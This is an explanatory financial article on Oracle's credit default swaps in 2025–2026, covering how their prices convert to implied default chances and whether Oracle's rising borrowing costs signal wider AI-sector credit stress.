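Some investors treated Oracle as an early warning for all AI spending. Oracle needs outside money to keep building, so if lenders lost faith in AI, it would run short of cash before Alphabet or Meta did. Others saw a special case, because Oracle entered the boom with heavy debts and gets nearly half of its backlog from OpenAI. Other AI builders' borrowing costs should rise with Oracle's or soon after if it is an early warning, but barely move if it is a special case.

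The cost of insuring other builders' debt rose in 2026. But in October, insuring Meta's or Nvidia's debt still cost about a third as much as insuring Oracle's. The companies whose debt cost about as much to insure as Oracle's, or more, also relied heavily on outside money.

### Why investors used Oracle to insure against AI losses

Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, said in October 2025 that she checked the price of Oracle's credit default swaps every morning, Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported. If people started to worry about Oracle's ability to pay, she said, "that's gonna be an early indication to us that people are getting nervous".

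Investors had few alternatives to Oracle's credit default swaps at the time. Most of the largest American companies had no actively traded swaps until late 2025, according to the research firm Bespoke, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mega-cap CDS market is new, and it's already flashing a warning* (2026). Oracle's swaps had traded since at least 2008, and the company's debts made their price sensitive to bad news about AI. Investors could buy them without owning any Oracle bonds.

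The buyer can profit even if Oracle never defaults. In early December 2025, protection on $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $128,000 a year for five years. A year later, a new contract cost about $385,000 a year. The older contract still had four years left at the lower price, so its owner could have sold it for roughly $800,000. That gain could offset losses on AI shares.

Banks had a more direct reason to buy swaps. Those that had made construction loans for Oracle's data centers bought them to protect themselves, Treasury & Risk reported. About $9.2 billion of swaps on Oracle's debt traded in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, 22 times as much as in the same period a year earlier.

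Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* reports that by September 2026, investors were trading more than $9 billion a week in credit default swaps on seven technology companies, including Oracle, up from less than $2 billion in July. Share investors were increasingly buying the swaps as a cheaper substitute for put options, which give the right to sell a share at a fixed price.

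This demand can push the price above what Oracle's own risk would justify. A bank that has reached its limit on lending to Oracle may buy protection at almost any price to keep its loans. A fund worried about Nvidia may buy Oracle's swaps because they trade more easily. If few investors want to sell protection, the price has to rise until someone does. John Lloyd, a senior credit investor, said in March 2026 that the rising price reflected how much borrowing AI infrastructure needed, rather than a poor view of Oracle's business, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by GMT8 Press.

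If hedging had distorted only the swaps, they would have cost much more than the spread on Oracle's bonds. On 2 November 2026, Oracle sold notes due in 2031 at 7.45%, a spread of 275 basis points, which implies a Treasury yield of 4.70%. By 4 December, its 2031 bonds yielded 8.47%. If the Treasury yield had not changed, their spread was about 377 basis points, almost the same as the 385 that the swaps cost that day.

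Bond investors wanted about as much compensation for lending to Oracle as swap sellers wanted for insuring its debt. Whatever distorted the swap prices could also have made the bonds too cheap, because traders who sell protection often bet against the bonds to limit their own risk. The amount of Oracle debt that funds already held could also keep the bonds cheap, as a portfolio manager told IFR in February.

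### From 36 to 385 basis points

The table gives the price of five-year protection on Oracle's debt, in basis points a year.

| Date | Price | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 36 | The press had not yet reported the $300 billion OpenAI contract |
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 | Banks were arranging $38 billion of loans for Oracle's sites |
| Early December 2025 | 128 | Oracle was about to raise its capex forecast |
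| 27 March 2026 | 198 | War in the Middle East had unsettled markets |
| 20 July 2026 | 203 | S&P had cut Oracle's rating, and a new Chinese AI model had hurt technology shares |
| 14 October 2026 | 288 | Shares in the data center operator CoreWeave fell 15% |
| 19 October 2026 | 322 | Swaps on several other AI companies reached records that month |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | News reports said OpenAI's revenue was behind target |

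The June and December 2025 prices come from AllMind's *Oracle Credit Fear Gauge Hits Highest Since 2009 on AI Bubble Fears*, and the November price comes from Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). The November figure was probably slightly out of date, since other reports give a price of 111 by 19 November. Prices also differ slightly between data providers, so small changes between rows mean little.

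These prices are consistent with a reported rise from under 60 basis points in autumn 2025 to about 300 by 12 November 2026. However, the price would have been under 60 only in early autumn 2025, and it had already passed 300 in October 2026. By December it was well above 300.

In late 2025, Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger of Morgan Stanley expected the price to pass 150 soon. They thought it might approach 200 if Oracle kept saying little about how it would finance its building, according to TechSpot's *Oracle's credit risk is spiking*. The price fell at first when Oracle published its plan in February, but it was close to 200 by late March. The plan may have had less effect than the analysts hoped, though the war was hurting other borrowers too. By mid-April, world share prices had fallen 8% since February and government borrowing costs had risen sharply, according to The New Arab's *IMF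 warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*.

The July record also had more than one cause. S&P cut Oracle's rating on 9 July, but the swaps did not close above their March peak until 17 July. That day, investors feared that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, would take business from OpenAI and others, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. When the swaps' price rose again the following Monday, Goldman Sachs' trading desk saw "signs of panic" among lenders to AI companies and called Oracle the clearest example, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026).

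The cause of December's rise was much closer to Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, little changed in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target. Oracle's swaps rose 21 basis points on 4 December, and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reported that its shares fell 7.8%. Investors saw little danger to Oracle's sales over the next twelve months but had more doubts about its fiscal 2030 revenue target of $225 billion, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*.

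### Turning the price into a chance of default

A swap's price gives a rough chance of default. Suppose a seller of protection expects to break even. Each year's payment must then cover the chance of default that year multiplied by the share of the debt that holders would lose. If s is the yearly price and L is the share lost, the yearly chance of default is about

h = s/L

and the chance of a default within five years is

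1 − e^(−5h).

Traders commonly assume holders would lose 60% of what they are owed. At 300 basis points, or 3%, h is 0.03/0.60, which is 5% a year, or about 22% over five years. December's price of 385 basis points gives 6.4% a year, or about 27% over five years.

The estimated chance of default depends heavily on the assumed loss. A price of 300 basis points implies a 17% chance over five years if bondholders would lose 80% in a default, but 31% if they would lose only 40%.

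These percentages likely overstate the chance of default, because sellers of protection charge more than they expect to lose. Oracle would be most likely to default in an AI slump, when many of the sellers' other investments would also be losing money, so they charge extra for that risk. Demand for hedging can raise the price further. If the true chance of default within five years were 10%, a price of about 126 basis points would cover the expected loss. At a price of 300, the other 174 would be payment for bearing the risk.

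Applying the same formula to stronger companies shows how much this matters. The table uses prices from mid-October 2026 and a 60% loss.

| Company | Price of five-year protection | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | about 1,090 | 60% |
| SoftBank | 424 | 30% |
| Oracle | 322 | 24% |
| SpaceX | 226 | 17% |
| Meta | 108 | 9% |
| Nvidia | 101 | 8% |

Nvidia earns enormous profits, so few people would expect it to have an 8% chance of default by 2031. Most of the 101 basis points it costs to insure Nvidia's debt probably reflects hedging and the premium investors want for bearing risk, rather than expected defaults. If all 101 basis points did, and Oracle's price included the same amount, Oracle's implied chance of default would fall from 24% to 17%. The right adjustment for Oracle is probably larger, since investors usually want a bigger premium from a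 riskier company.

The formula is more useful for following one company over time. Oracle's implied five-year chance of default rose from 3% in June 2025 to 27% in December 2026. The premium probably grew too, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

### Moving together, but far apart

On many days, Oracle's credit moved with that of other AI companies. On 14 October 2026, its swaps rose by 26 basis points and those on SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose by 24, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. Swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also reached records, though at much lower prices. Those records mean less than Oracle's because most of these markets were only about a year old, whereas Oracle's price had passed its 2008 peak.

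Shares sometimes moved together too. On 3 November, the day after Oracle announced its $20 billion sale of stock and notes, Oracle's shares rose 6%, CoreWeave's 7% and Microsoft's 2%, Moadel reported. CoreWeave's larger gain suggests that investors were not reacting only to Oracle's own finances. But one day's rise is weak evidence, because CoreWeave's shares swing widely and had fallen sharply in October.

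At other times, Oracle's shares moved mainly on its own news. They rose 10.7% on 28 October, when it announced its cap on fundraising. By the close on 2 November, they had fallen 17.5% to $119.22. About half of that fall came after Oracle filed to sell the stock and notes.

The difference in swap prices supports the view that Oracle is a special case. Meta's and Nvidia's swaps suggest that AI exposure added roughly 100 basis points to the price for a very profitable company in October. Oracle's swaps were priced at 322, so roughly two-thirds of that came from something those companies did not share, such as Oracle's debt or its dependence on OpenAI.

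AI risk and debt can't be separated this neatly, though, because each makes the other worse. An AI slump that only reduced Meta's profits could leave Oracle unable to refinance its bonds. Part of Oracle's extra 220 basis points therefore reflects the same fear of an AI slump, which Oracle is less able to withstand.

SpaceX, SoftBank and CoreWeave also make it hard to treat Oracle as unique. CoreWeave is much smaller, loses money and owes nearly $50 billion, and its bonds due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar in October. SpaceX has rocket and satellite businesses but is also spending heavily on AI. By August its 30-year bonds yielded 7.3%, not far below the nearly 7.8% on Oracle's long notes, according to Mark (2026), in *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record*.

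Oracle's case therefore seems most informative about builders that need investors' money to finish projects they have started. It is much less informative about companies whose established businesses could cover the losses from a mistake, even though two of those, Amazon and Alphabet, now also have negative free cash flow.

Some of the rise in Oracle's borrowing costs came from higher Treasury yields rather than AI, especially on its shortest notes. By Ehsan's figures, the wider spread over Treasuries accounted for 1.45 points of the 2.45-point increase on the three-year notes between February and November.

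### What the prices can tell investors about AI's returns

None of these prices directly measures whether AI data centers earn more than they cost. Lenders get no share of a large profit, so swaps and bonds respond mainly to the chance of a very bad outcome. AI spending could earn a good return on average while the price of Oracle's swaps kept rising, if the profits went to companies that Oracle does not serve.

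December's news about OpenAI shows why it is hard to generalize from Oracle to the whole industry. The price of Oracle's credit default swaps would probably rise whether OpenAI was losing customers to a rival or customers everywhere were spending less on AI, but only the second would be bad news for the whole industry. Project loan prices are even harder to interpret because they also depend on local permits and power.

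Conversely, a low swap price can overstate investors' confidence in a company's data centers. Protection on Meta is cheap mainly because Meta can repay its debts from advertising revenue, so the price would stay fairly low even if investors expected its data centers to lose money.

Share prices are more useful in one respect, because shareholders gain from good results and lose from bad ones. But besides AI returns, share prices also reflect a company's other businesses, interest rates and the issue of new shares. Oracle's share price fell by more than half between the end of May and early December 2026, although its revenue from renting out computing more than doubled over the year to August. Investors were revising their expectations for the years after 2027, for which there are no results yet.

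Nvidia's shares and swaps are especially poor evidence about data centers' returns. Nvidia is paid when it sells a chip, whether or not the buyer earns the money back. Its business would suffer only later, if disappointed buyers ordered less.

### How much the sector borrowed

Early in 2026, estimates of how much hyperscalers would borrow that year ranged from about $190 billion to $300 billion. Goldman Sachs later forecast $250 billion for five companies, according to Mark. Four of them, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, had already sold about $194 billion of bonds by early July. Alphabet's $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter and Oracle's $10 billion in November would bring the total to about $233 billion, not counting any other sales in the second half. Borrowing for the year therefore probably exceeded Goldman's forecast, and may have exceeded the highest early estimate.

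Hedgeweek's wider count, which includes smaller AI companies and other kinds of borrowers, put AI-related borrowing at $466 billion by 20 October 2026, up from $101 billion in the same period of 2025. Oracle's February notes were only about 5% of that total, so its borrowing needs cannot explain the surge.

Longer-term forecasts look less out of date. Axios reported in February that analysts at Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had projected up to $1.5 trillion of new technology debt for AI over the next few years. At their 2026 pace, AI companies would borrow that much in about two and a half years.

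Investors bought this debt but wanted to be paid more for it. Theodore Bair, an investment strategist at the bank BNY, had warned in December 2025 that so much borrowing "could strain corporate bond markets, widening spreads and heightening volatility". AI companies' credit costs later rose, which fits his warning but could also reflect growing doubts about AI profits.

The borrowing has also made broad bond funds more dependent on technology companies. These companies accounted for 16.7% of bonds issued worldwide by non-financial companies in 2025, up from 11.6% in 2024, according to BriefGlance's *S&P Warns of AI Debt and Private Credit Risks in 2026 Outlook* (2026). A saver who buys such a fund to balance technology shares now gets less protection from an AI slump.

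### Where losses could spread

If Oracle defaulted and its lenders lost 60% of the $135 billion it owes in notes and loans, they would lose about $81 billion. Oracle's shareholders have already lost far more without setting off a financial crisis. The company's market value fell from $922 billion in September 2025 to $361 billion on 2 November 2026.

Losses on debt can do more damage than losses on shares, because many lenders use borrowed money or have promised to repay their own investors quickly. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), a chapter of its twice-yearly financial stability report, examines how such weaknesses can amplify an ordinary shock.

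Bond funds often let investors withdraw their money daily. If Oracle's bonds fell sharply and investors withdrew, the funds would have to sell assets, and they might choose sound bonds that were easier to sell. The prices of those bonds would then fall too. The IMF warned that forced selling by hedge funds and other investors who use borrowed money could have the same effect.

Insurers are less likely to sell in a hurry, because they know roughly when they must pay claims. But regulators generally require them to hold more capital against lower-rated debt, so a wave of downgrades could make them stop lending to new data centers. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, hold loans that rarely trade, so their losses may take months to appear. Banks that lend to the funds could then lose money too.

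Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that borrowing kept off the hyperscalers' own balance sheets was increasing insurers' and private credit funds' exposure to those companies, according to AllMind's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks*. Oracle's project loans are an example of this borrowing. An insurer might own Oracle's notes, part of a loan to one of its developers and a stake in a private credit fund that lends to another. All three investments depend on Oracle paying rent or interest, and much of that depends on OpenAI.

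Credit default swaps transfer such losses without eliminating them. A bank can insure a construction loan by buying swaps on Oracle's debt, and the seller then has to pay the bank if Oracle defaults. But the swaps would not cover the bank's loss if a late permit caused the developer to fail while Oracle kept paying its debts.

In April, the IMF considered high government debt, borrowers' need to refinance, and the close ties between banks and governments more urgent dangers than AI lending. It described private credit as a growing but possibly less urgent weakness. It also warned that tighter funding could strain AI borrowers, The New Arab reported. Since then, the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default has roughly doubled, and AI companies have borrowed much more.

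Robert Dafforn, chief investment officer of Polus Capital, which invests in troubled companies' debt, was more worried about the links between AI companies. He warned in October that heavy borrowing and interconnected financing could magnify losses if weaker companies got into trouble. CoreWeave is more likely than Oracle to get into trouble first, judging by the price of its credit default swaps. If CoreWeave failed, lenders might charge Oracle more interest or refuse to refinance its bonds, even if all of Oracle's customers were still paying on time.
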